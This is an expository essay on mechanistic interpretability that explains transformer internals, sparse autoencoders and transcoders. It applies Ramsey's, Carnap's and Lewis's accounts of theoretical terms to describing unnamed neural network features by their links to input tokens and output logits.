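# Describing Neural Network Features by Their Relations to Input Tokens and Output Logits

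## How a language model's features connect to its inputs and outputs

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those vectors represent and how the network computes with them. Researchers in this field break the vectors down into units called features. Some features have an obvious name, such as "the word *digital*", but many do not. Researchers can describe a nameless feature by its relations to the pieces of input text that activate it, the pieces of output text it makes more likely, and the other features in between. The philosopher Frank Ramsey similarly treated the theoretical terms of a science as placeholders that get their meaning from their connections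 to things people can already talk about.

### From a token to a probability

Most current language models are transformers, which take in and produce text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that an 18-layer transformer continues the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 65 percent. The computation at the last token, "of", involves all the parts of the network that matter for the rest of this section.

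The model first looks up the token's embedding, a fixed vector in the matrix $W_E$. The word "of" has the same embedding in every text, so at this stage the vector contains nothing about Jordan or about sport. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A standard layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write their effect on the residual stream $h$ as

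$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer $L$, the stream is therefore a plain sum of the embedding and everything that the layers have added:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

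An attention module consists of several attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another, so in the example heads must have carried something from "Jordan" to the last position, "of". At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "of" with the key at each position up to that point, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies that sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "of". Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it takes and how it writes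 it to the stream.

The MLP works on each position separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, in the original transformer the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the layer's neurons. There are typically about four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

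At the top of the network a normalization step rescales the final vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_v = e^{\text{logit}_v} / \sum_w e^{\text{logit}_w}$. Because $h_L$ is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too. On a given input the normalization amounts to division by a single number $s$, once its fixed parts go into the neighbouring weights. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, shows that one can then move $W_U$ inside the sum:

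$$\text{logit}_v = \tfrac{1}{s}\; u_v \cdot \Big(h_0 + \sum_k (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)\Big),$$

where $u_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $v$. Every component thus makes its own contribution to the score for "basketball", and a researcher can read that contribution off.

One term in the sum comes from the product $W_U W_E$, which takes a token's embedding straight to the logits without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues note that this path can only express which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", and that $W_U$ is therefore not the inverse of $W_E$. A feature's relation to input tokens therefore doesn't determine its relation to output tokens, or vice versa.

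The two ends of the network are also easier to understand than the layers between them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", averaged the differences between their embeddings, and used the result as a direction of meaning. They placed 301 words on 28 such directions and compared the positions with survey respondents' ratings of the same words. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, which is far from a perfect match, though such ratings are themselves noisy. Kozlowski and colleagues explain that these directions are easier to find in an embedding matrix because each of its vectors belongs to one token, while the vectors inside the layers are further removed from any token.

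### From neurons to features

For the space between the ends, the natural first choice of unit is the single neuron. It works badly, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several concepts that have nothing to do with one another. The usual explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a simple model of it. Each feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$, and the vector in the network is the weighted sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. To read feature $i$ back, take the dot product of $h$ with its direction:

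$$w_i \cdot h = f_i \lVert w_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

If all the feature directions are perpendicular, the second term is zero. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the second term becomes interference.

Suppose three features have unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −½. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the readout for feature 1 is −½, which a ReLU turns into the correct value, zero. If all three are active with value 1, each readout is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and all three values are lost. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

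Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Shi and colleagues describe another possible cause of polysemantic neurons, which is that feature directions may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons' axes. Under either explanation, the sensible unit to study is a direction in the vector space, and the problem is to find the right directions.

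A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary for this purpose. It takes a vector $x$ from one place in the model and rewrites it as a combination of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ has many more entries than $x$, and on any input most of them are zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of $z$, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$. Shrinking these entries and lengthening the directions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one.

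Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature, which has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, is the direction the feature reads. Its dot product with $x$, plus a constant, determines how active the feature is. The decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction the feature writes, in proportion to its activation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object to the common practice of identifying a feature with its decoder vector alone, since reading and writing are different operations and either can be intelligible when the other is not. A description by relations needs both vectors, because the encoder vector determines a feature's incoming links and the decoder vector determines its outgoing links.

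Transcoders use the same two equations as sparse autoencoders but have a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the error term becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\rVert^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output. A transcoder therefore imitates a computation instead of describing a vector, which matters when connecting features in different layers. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a sparse autoencoder feature before an MLP and one after it, and the connection between the two features changes from input to input. Transcoder features replace those neurons, and the path from one feature to the next runs through the residual stream. The dictionaries are large, with 163,840 features in each layer's transcoder in *Latent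 Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest such dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence, so the test was harder than a random sample would have been. Even so, the features miss a good part of what the MLPs compute. Good scores on other tests also need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse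 autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Interventions on a feature

A stronger test is to change a feature and measure what happens downstream. Since features enter the model's vectors as a sum, moving feature $i$ from its activation $z_i$ to a new value $z_i'$ changes the vector by

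$$(z_i' - z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector. The rest of the vector, including whatever the dictionary failed to capture, stays in place.

The basic interventions differ in where the feature's new activation value comes from. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which subtracts $z_i d_i$. Steering sets it to another value the researcher picks. Ameisen and colleagues often flip the activation's sign, which subtracts $2z_i d_i$, twice as much as ablation does. Patching copies the value from another run. For instance, one could record a feature's activation on a prompt about a tennis player and insert it while the model processes the prompt about Jordan. Barez and colleagues also use the term "activation patching" for replacement by zero or by an average. In each case, they measure the effect as the difference in some score, such as the logit of "basketball", between the normal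 run and the altered one.

These interventions test only a feature's effects on later parts of the model. They set $z_i$ by hand, which bypasses the encoder vector, so they don't show what normally turns the feature on. Liu and Deng make this point about their own ablations. Checking an incoming link requires changing an input token or an earlier feature and seeing whether $z_i$ changes.

Moving a representation along one direction also moves it along any direction that overlaps with the first. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted word embeddings along one direction of meaning and then asked the model about other qualities. The side effects were larger when the directions overlapped more. For example, shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model describe it as kinder. The researchers argue that these overlaps partly reflect real associations in language, not just the crowding of directions.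 Their experiment used embeddings, but the same geometry applies to features deeper in the network.

### Features that resist naming

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues did this by hand for 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which kind each one was. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, and were unsure about 8 in each group. The rate is high because the standard is lenient. Shi and colleagues observe that a feature can have a clear pattern in its strongest examples and still have no effect on what the network does next.

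Features are easiest to name near the network's input and output. Ameisen and colleagues report that early layers contain many features that respond to a particular token or a few related ones, and late layers contain many that promote a particular token as the next word. Liu and Deng found the same division in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using only the weights. They measured the share of features whose encoder vector matches a coherent cluster of input tokens, and separately the share whose decoder vector matches a coherent cluster of output tokens. The input share is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The output share starts near zero and exceeds 50 percent at the last layer. The exact shares depend on the thresholds they chose, but the trend with depth held when they varied them. In two Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for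 embedding and unembedding, both shares are high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. On average, only about a quarter of features in these models have a coherent cluster of output tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues describe features in the middle layers as more abstract and harder to label. One reason may be that people have no word for what a feature tracks. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and add that it need not have a natural description in human language. Other features are better described by their function than by a meaning. Liu and Deng point to features that change which positions a later attention head draws on, and such a feature may correspond to no input or output token. In other cases, the problem is the feature dictionary. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues found active on the Jordan prompt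 responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan", so an accurate list of its relations might still describe two unrelated things.

Ameisen and colleagues label middle-layer features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they directly promote, and the features they connect to. Even an ordinary name for a feature is therefore based largely on its relations. A feature's connections can be measured, for example with an attribution graph, which maps the links among tokens, features and logits on a single prompt. Without the name, only the relations remain, and many of them lead only to other features that may be just as hard to name. Can we describe an unnamed feature by its relations to tokens and logits, and how indirect can those relations be?

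## Ramsey's treatment of theoretical terms, applied to a network

A physicist explaining the word "electron" faces much the same problem as a researcher with an unnamed feature. Nobody can point to an electron, and most of what physicists know about electrons involves charge, fields and other things that are equally hard to point to. In 1929, Ramsey proposed a way to deal with such words, and Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis later developed it into the forms philosophers use today.

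### Ramsey's "Theories"

In *Theories* (written in 1929 and published posthumously), Ramsey divides a theory's vocabulary into a primary system, which uses existing terms to describe the facts to be explained, and a secondary system, which contains the terms the theory adds. Axioms describe how the secondary terms behave, and a "dictionary" defines each primary term using secondary ones.

His example is a person who at each moment sees blue, red or nothing, who sometimes feels their eyes open or close, and who sometimes takes a step forward or backward. To explain these experiences, Ramsey supposes that the person moves around a circle of three places. The first place is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third changes colour according to some unknown rule. Let $\varphi(n)$ be 1 if the person sees blue at time $n$, −1 if they see red and 0 if they see nothing.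 Let $\alpha(n)$ be the place where they are, $\beta(n,m)$ the colour of place $m$, and $\gamma(n)$ a number that is 1 when their eyes are open and 0 when they are shut. The dictionary entry for seeing is then

$$\varphi(n) = \gamma(n)\,\beta(n,\alpha(n)).$$

Ramsey found no simple way to reverse the dictionary and define the places in terms of the experiences. Adding up the person's steps gives their position only relative to an unknown starting place, and the equations don't determine the colours of the places. The secondary system has five functions (position, eyes, and a colour for each of three places), while the primary system has three. Ramsey thought that every useful theory has a surplus of this kind.

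Ramsey also considers defining each secondary statement by the evidence for it, so that "place 2 is blue" would mean that the person's experiences prove that place 2 is blue. This also fails, because a person who has never opened their eyes at place 2 has no proof that it is blue at either of two successive moments. The definition then makes place 2 "not blue" at both moments, which contradicts the axiom that its color alternates. Definitions that each look reasonable can therefore make the theory false when combined.

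Ramsey's way out is to claim only that something fits the theory. In the example, the experiences must be such that *some* $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ satisfy the axioms and the dictionary. In general, let $T(t_1,\dots,t_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m)$ be a theory written as one long sentence, with new terms $t_i$ and terms $o_j$ that people already understand. Replacing each new term with a variable and putting "there is" in front gives what philosophers now call the Ramsey sentence:

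$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\; T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m).$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), the Ramsey sentence has the same consequences in the $o$-vocabulary as the original theory, so nothing testable is lost. Later discoveries about the same entities must be stated within the scope of the opening "there is". Ramsey compares these statements to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story.

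### Carnap's version and Lewis's

Carnap thought he had come to the idea independently. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, quotes a letter in which Carnap admits that he presented it as his own at a conference in 1955, and later found the passage in his copy of Ramsey's book, underlined in his own hand. Carnap used the idea to separate a theory's factual claims from its definitions. The Ramsey sentence, $T^R$, contains all the factual claims. The conditional $T^R \rightarrow T$, now known as the Carnap sentence, contains the definitions: if anything fits the theory, then the new terms refer to things that fit it. Together the two sentences are logically equivalent to $T$.

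Carnap used temperature to illustrate an awkward property of the Ramsey sentence. "There is a quantity whose value in Santa Barbara yesterday was such-and-such" is grammatical, but it could be about anything. To make it about temperature, one has to add everything else the theory contains about temperature, including its connections to other theoretical quantities. Psillos describes the Ramsey sentence as characterizing theoretical terms holistically, as a set. Carnap then tried to recover separate definitions with a logical device that picks an arbitrary set of entities from those that fit the theory. He was content with the arbitrariness because it left scientists free to add postulates later that narrow down what their terms refer to.

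Lewis was not content with Ramsey's treatment. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) argues that a theory's new terms refer to something only if exactly one set of entities fits the theory. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) explains the idea with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X met Z in the billiard room, among other things. The guests have never heard these names, but they come to understand them through the story, because each name stands for whoever played a certain role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then X is Plum. Lewis stresses that the guests infer this identity rather than adopt it for convenience.

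Formally, the new terms are defined together:

$$(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \text{the one and only } (x_1,\dots,x_n) \text{ such that } T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m).$$

If nothing fits the theory, or if several sets of entities do, the terms refer to nothing. Lewis makes an exception for small mistakes. If the detective is wrong about when Y went to the attic, "Y" still refers to the person who comes closest to fitting the story, provided that person comes close enough and no one else comes equally close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by George Bealer (1978) that Lewis's proposed definitions do not count as definitions, and a partial defence of Lewis from 2026.

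One of Lewis's examples in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* resembles the case of a neural network. Engineers describe a machine by rules of the form "when the machine is in state $t_i$, this input puts it into state $t_j$ and produces that output". The rules don't specify what the states are physically. The engineers later work out the machine's internal structure and find physical states that follow the rules, such as particular voltages and positions of moving parts. If no other physical states follow the rules, the engineers must conclude that these are the states they had been naming.

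### A network with four nodes

Extending the method to the features of a language model is a reconstruction, and Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis made no such claim themselves. A very small invented network is enough to show how it works. The network has four nodes: the input token "thunder", two features called $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the logit of the output token "lightning". A researcher has found three links between them:

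1. The token "thunder" activates $f_1$.
2. $f_1$ activates $f_2$.
3. $f_2$ raises the logit of "lightning".

If $A(x,y)$ means that $x$ activates $y$, and $R(x,y)$ means that $x$ raises the logit of $y$, then the researcher's theory is

$$T(f_1,f_2;\,\text{thunder},\text{lightning}) = A(\text{thunder},f_1)\wedge A(f_1,f_2)\wedge R(f_2,\text{lightning}),$$

and its Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\,\big[A(\text{thunder},x_1)\wedge A(x_1,x_2)\wedge R(x_2,\text{lightning})\big].$$

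In English, there are two features such that the token "thunder" activates the first, the first activates the second, and the second raises the logit of "lightning". The names $f_1$ and $f_2$ are gone, leaving two tokens, the relations "activates" and "raises the logit of", the general word "feature", and the logical words "there are" and "and". "Feature" can stay because it only means an entry in a trained dictionary, which one can understand without knowing what any particular entry represents.

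Lewis's definition of $f_1$ is then "the first member of the only pair of features that fits this description", and $f_2$ is the second member of that pair. Each description mentions the other feature, but this isn't circular, because the sentence introduces both at once and relates them to input tokens and output logits. Although $f_2$ has no direct link to any input token here, someone who has never heard of $f_1$ can still understand the description of $f_2$.

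Suppose the researcher later finds that $f_2$ also lowers the logit of "sunny". Following Ramsey, they have to add this inside the brackets, as a fourth clause about $x_2$. A separate sentence, "there is a feature that lowers the logit of 'sunny'", could be true because of some other feature, so it would add nothing to the description of $f_2$.

The relations need fixed meanings too. John Winnie had proved that a theory can never have just one realization, but his proof allows a relation such as "bigger than" to keep its usual meaning for tables and chairs while taking on a different one for theoretical entities. Lewis replies that we already understand "bigger than" and have no reason to let its meaning vary. The same question arises over "activates" in the second clause, where both nodes are hidden. If "activates" could stand for any relation, the clause would exclude almost nothing, which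 is close to the objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against describing things by structure alone. We can define "activates" by an intervention, so that $f_1$ activates $f_2$ if raising the activation of $f_1$, with everything else at that layer unchanged, raises the activation of $f_2$.

Three clauses would not be enough in a real model. The token "thunder" would activate many features, and several pairs would probably fit the description. The description would need more clauses about other tokens, the strength of each link, and which links are absent. Lewis notes that strengthening a theory in this way lowers the risk of several realizations but raises the risk of having none. A link between features may also hold on most prompts and fail on some. Taken strictly, a description that ignores these exceptions fits nothing, so a description of a real network would have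 to rely on Lewis's allowance for approximate fits.

### Observable terms and old terms

Carnap held that only observational words may stay in the Ramsey sentence, and he distinguished two senses of "observable". Philosophers call a property observable if people can perceive it directly, without instruments or inference. Physicists also count quantities that an instrument can measure fairly simply, such as temperature. The probability of "lightning" is observable only in the physicists' sense, since finding it requires running the model on a computer. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement.

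Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Someone who sees only the model's output probabilities can therefore check whether a feature raises the logit for "lightning" relative to those of other tokens, but needs access to the model's internals to read the logit itself.

The physicist's standard is too broad. The model learned the embedding of "thunder" in training, but anyone with the weights can print it, just as they can print the token. They can also print the row of $W_U$ for "lightning" and the activation of $f_1$. If being easy to measure were enough, a description could end at any of these, and the researcher would have no reason to trace $f_1$ back to a token.

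Lewis instead defines $o$-terms as old terms, those we understood before the theory was introduced. In the detective story they include "attic" and "billiard room", and Lewis says that the "O" doesn't stand for "observational". Old terms can also include mathematical terms and causal words such as "because". This standard separates a token from its vector. English speakers knew the word "thunder" and could recognize it in a text before anyone trained the model, but nobody had any prior understanding of the numbers in its embedding. A description can still mention the vectors if an old term picks them out, as in "the embedding of 'thunder'", but it can't assume that the vectors themselves are already understood.

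### Access without meaning

The analogy with physics has a weak point. Ramsey's method was meant for entities that scientists can detect only through their effects, but a researcher can read the activation of $f_1$ on any prompt to several decimal places. They can also set it to zero and run the model again, whereas a physicist can't switch off an electron's charge to see what changes.

A criterion from the philosopher Joseph Sneed makes the difference precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term is theoretical with respect to a theory if every method of finding out what it applies to relies on some axiom of that theory. Force is theoretical with respect to classical mechanics, because every way of measuring a force presupposes Newton's laws or a law about some special force. The activation of $f_1$ is not theoretical with respect to the theory of the links, because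 a researcher can compute it from the model's internal vector and the dictionary's encoder without assuming that "thunder" activates $f_1$ or that $f_1$ activates $f_2$. The activation does depend on the trained dictionary, and whether the dictionary has found units that the model really uses is a separate question.

The researcher does not understand what the activation means. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as fur or a dog's head. A dictionary supplies many vehicles, each identified by an index, but does not specify their contents.

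This difference is less of a problem for Lewis's version than for Ramsey's. In the detective story, the guests can already see Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and they learn which role each of them played. A researcher who knows that feature 4,213 in a certain layer is the only one to fit the role of $f_1$ has learned the same kind of thing. The order of discovery is the reverse of that in Lewis's machine, where the engineers knew the rules before they knew the physical states. Researchers can inspect a network's states from the start, but they have to find the rules. The claim that some $x_1$ and $x_2$ *exist* is therefore less interesting than it is in physics, and most of the interest is in the claim about what they do.

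A feature's role may or may not be enough to give its content. Lewis thought that ordinary names for mental states are defined by roles. On his view, pain is the state with certain typical causes and effects, including stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Someone who rejects that view of the mind can still accept the description of $f_1$ as a correct account of what the feature does in the network, but deny that it specifies what the feature represents.

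### Theory in the choice of tokens

A well-known objection to this approach is that no vocabulary is free of theory. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler saw different things when they watched the sun rise, because they held different astronomical theories. Paul Feyerabend went further and held that all terms are theoretical. Hilary Putnam objected instead that words for observable properties also apply to things no one can observe. Newton, for example, used colour words in his theory of light particles.

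Putnam's point is not much of a problem here. Lewis expects old words to apply to new things, and the four-node theory depends on this, since "activates" has to mean the same for a hidden feature as for a token. Hanson's objection has a closer counterpart in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers are made by a procedure that builds tokens from character sequences common in some collection of text, so the set of tokens, supposedly a neutral endpoint, depends partly on engineers' decisions and the text they used. One tokenizer might keep "thunder" whole, while another splits it into "th" and "under". With the second tokenizer, the description of $f_1$ would have to start from two pieces that have nothing to do with weather.

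Carnap replied to such worries that the line between observation and theory is a matter of degree, and that philosophers may draw it where it is useful. He allowed it to vary with the observer, since colours are not observable for someone who is colour-blind. Lewis and Sneed have a stronger answer, because they require only that the non-theoretical terms be independent of the theory in question. Tokens meet this requirement, since engineers fixed the tokenizer before anyone proposed a theory of the model's features, and running it on a sentence requires no assumption about $f_1$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Gerhard Schurz's test of whether people can learn to apply a term by being shown examples. Tokens should pass it easily, since people can learn where the boundaries fall by looking at split text.

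These replies show that tokens can serve as endpoints for a theory of one model. But to compare descriptions of two models with different tokenizers, a researcher would have to restate both in terms of strings of characters, so that "th" followed by "under" and the single token "thunder" count as the same input. A token is also only a piece of text, so we can't tell from a feature's response to the token "thunder" whether it would respond to a description of a storm that never uses the word.

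### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, come close to this approach from another direction. They start from a mathematical theory of reasons for belief, and treat a neuron as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others. First they choose a set of situations, for example a set of prompts. A proposition is then a subset of these situations, so "the prompt has a positive sentiment" is the set of all the positive prompts. The neuron's *reasons vector* $r$ lists its activation in each situation. Given a prior probability $b(w_k)$ for each situation $w_k$, the neuron changes it to

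$$b'(w_k) = \frac{e^{r_k}\,b(w_k)}{\sum_j e^{r_j}\,b(w_j)}.$$

The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition $A$ is half the logarithm of the change in its odds:

$$D = \tfrac12 \log \frac{b'(A)/b'(\text{not }A)}{b(A)/b(\text{not }A)}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 1 on two positive prompts and −1 on two negative ones, and all four prompts are equally likely, the odds of "positive" go from 1 to $e^2$, so the strength is 1. A single neuron can support several unrelated propositions at once, so a polysemantic neuron can be described without giving it a single name.

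Hornischer and Leitgeb tested these descriptions with interventions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, they used 1,024 sentences from film reviews to find the entries of the residual stream that most strongly support or oppose a positive sentiment. They then changed ten entries in the last layer on new sentences that the model had classified correctly. This flipped the model's answer from positive to negative in 97.9 percent of cases, and a similar intervention flipped it from negative to positive in 98.6 percent. The changes were large, pushing the most supportive entries to several times their current value with the sign reversed. They were also made directly before the unembedding, so they had the shortest possible path to the output. In an image classifier for handwritten digits, where the researchers intervened on a hidden layer, producing a specific answer was much harder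 than spoiling the right one. Changing 20 neurons moved the prediction off the correct digit every time for nine of the ten digits, but forced a chosen digit only about 60 percent of the time for most digits.

Like a Ramsey sentence, Hornischer and Leitgeb's method describes hidden units in terms that people already understand, but it relates each neuron directly to propositions about the input, without mentioning any other neuron. It therefore resembles the definitions by evidence that Ramsey rejected, and it has a similar limitation. The descriptions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ could both be accurate and still omit whether one activates the other. Hornischer and Leitgeb point out that the model's weights connect the reasons vectors into a "network of reasons", but they leave extracting an understandable network from it to future work.

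## Reading a feature directly against input tokens and output logits

The shortest relational description of a feature links it directly to a token. An input token activates the feature, or the feature raises or lowers an output token's logit. Researchers can estimate both kinds of link for every token in the vocabulary from the weights of the model and the dictionary, without running the model on any text. These estimates take little compute, but they leave out most of what the network computes between its input and output.

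### Input tokens and the encoder vector

The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's embedding measures how strongly the bare token would drive the feature. Let $w_i$ be the encoder vector of feature $i$, $b_i$ its constant and $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$. A feature that read nothing but the embedding would have the activation

$$z_i(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot e_v + b_i).$$

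Suppose an invented model has three-dimensional embeddings, and one of its features has the encoder vector (2, 1, −1) and the constant −1.5.

| Token | Embedding | Dot product | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thunder" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 | 1.5 |
| "drum" | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| "sunny" | (0, −1, 1) | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

Only "thunder" activates the feature. The constant lowers all three scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it keeps "drum" from activating the feature. The three embeddings here have the same length. In a real model the lengths differ, and a long embedding can score highly even when its direction is a poor match, so it often makes sense to divide each embedding by its length first.

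A feature beyond the first layer reads the embedding plus everything that the layers below it have added. If $a_k$ is what layer $k$ added at that position, the input to the ReLU for a feature that reads the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$w_i\cdot e_v + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w_i\cdot a_k + b_i.$$

In "the storm beat like a drum", the lower layers might add (0.5, 1, 0) at "drum" because "storm" appears earlier in the sentence. The dot product of this vector with the encoder vector is 2, so the input to the ReLU is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and "drum" activates the feature as strongly as "thunder" does by itself. The dot product with the embedding still gives one term of the sum exactly, but each layer adds more terms that it doesn't include.

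### Word pieces, context and rare tokens

Some of the first additions put split words back together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) uses a sentence with the word "crookedly", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives as several tokens, including "ook" and "edly". The embedding of "ook" contains nothing about being crooked. To represent the word, an early attention head has to carry information from the earlier tokens to the last one, where an MLP can respond to the combination and write a direction for the whole word. A feature that responds to "crookedly" reads that direction, but $W_E$ has no vector for the word because it isn't a single token. The tokens whose embeddings best match the feature may be fragments of the word, or they may match by chance.

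Context also changes how the network represents whole words. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. As they increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, they recorded where the residual stream at that position lay on the line between its value for pure $B$ and its value for pure $A$. In the early layers, it moved along this line roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed near one country's value and then switched sharply to the other's at some value of $\alpha$. A dot product with the blended embedding changes linearly with $\alpha$, so it can't reproduce that switch. Features in these layers therefore read the result of a nonlinear computation on the embedding.

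Rarely trained tokens cause problems even in the first layer. Engineers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a username that fills thousands of lines in the first may get its own token and then hardly ever occur in the second. Apart from any general shrinking of the weights, training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears in the input, so a rare token's embedding stays close to its random starting value or drifts toward zero. If the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, training also changes these embeddings by lowering the logits of tokens that don't come next. This pushes all the rare tokens in similar directions and adds no information about how people use them.

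The dot product of an encoder vector with an untrained embedding is therefore mostly chance. In 2,500 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{2500} = 0.02$, and the largest of a thousand such dot products would be about 0.065. If a feature's strongest real match is not far above that, a few meaningless tokens can appear near the top of its list. Such a token really would drive a first-layer feature by that amount if someone typed it, but the match doesn't show what the feature does on ordinary text. A researcher can leave out tokens that are rare in the training text, if that text is available, or look for embeddings that have barely changed from their starting values.

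### Output logits and the decoder vector

On the output side, the decoder vector $d_i$ takes the place of the encoder vector and $W_U$ takes the place of $W_E$. An active feature contributes

$$\Delta\text{logit}_v = \frac{z_i}{s}\; u_v\cdot d_i$$

along the direct path to the logit of token $v$, where $u_v$ is again the token's row of $W_U$ and $s$ the divisor in the final normalization. Let the invented feature have the decoder vector (0, 1, 2), and let the rows of $W_U$ be (0, 1, 1) for "lightning", (1, 0, 0) for "table" and (0, 0, −1) for "sunny". The dot products are 3, 0 and −2. With an activation of 1.5 and $s = 3$, the feature raises the logit of "lightning" by 1.5 and lowers that of "sunny" by 1. The difference between the two logits grows by 2.5, so the odds of "lightning" against "sunny" go up about twelvefold.

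Researchers usually apply the final normalization to the decoder vector as if it were the whole residual stream, then multiply by $W_U$. This gives the wrong size for the effect, because in a real run the normalization divides by the size of the full stream. The tokens still rank in the same order, since every score is divided by the same positive number.

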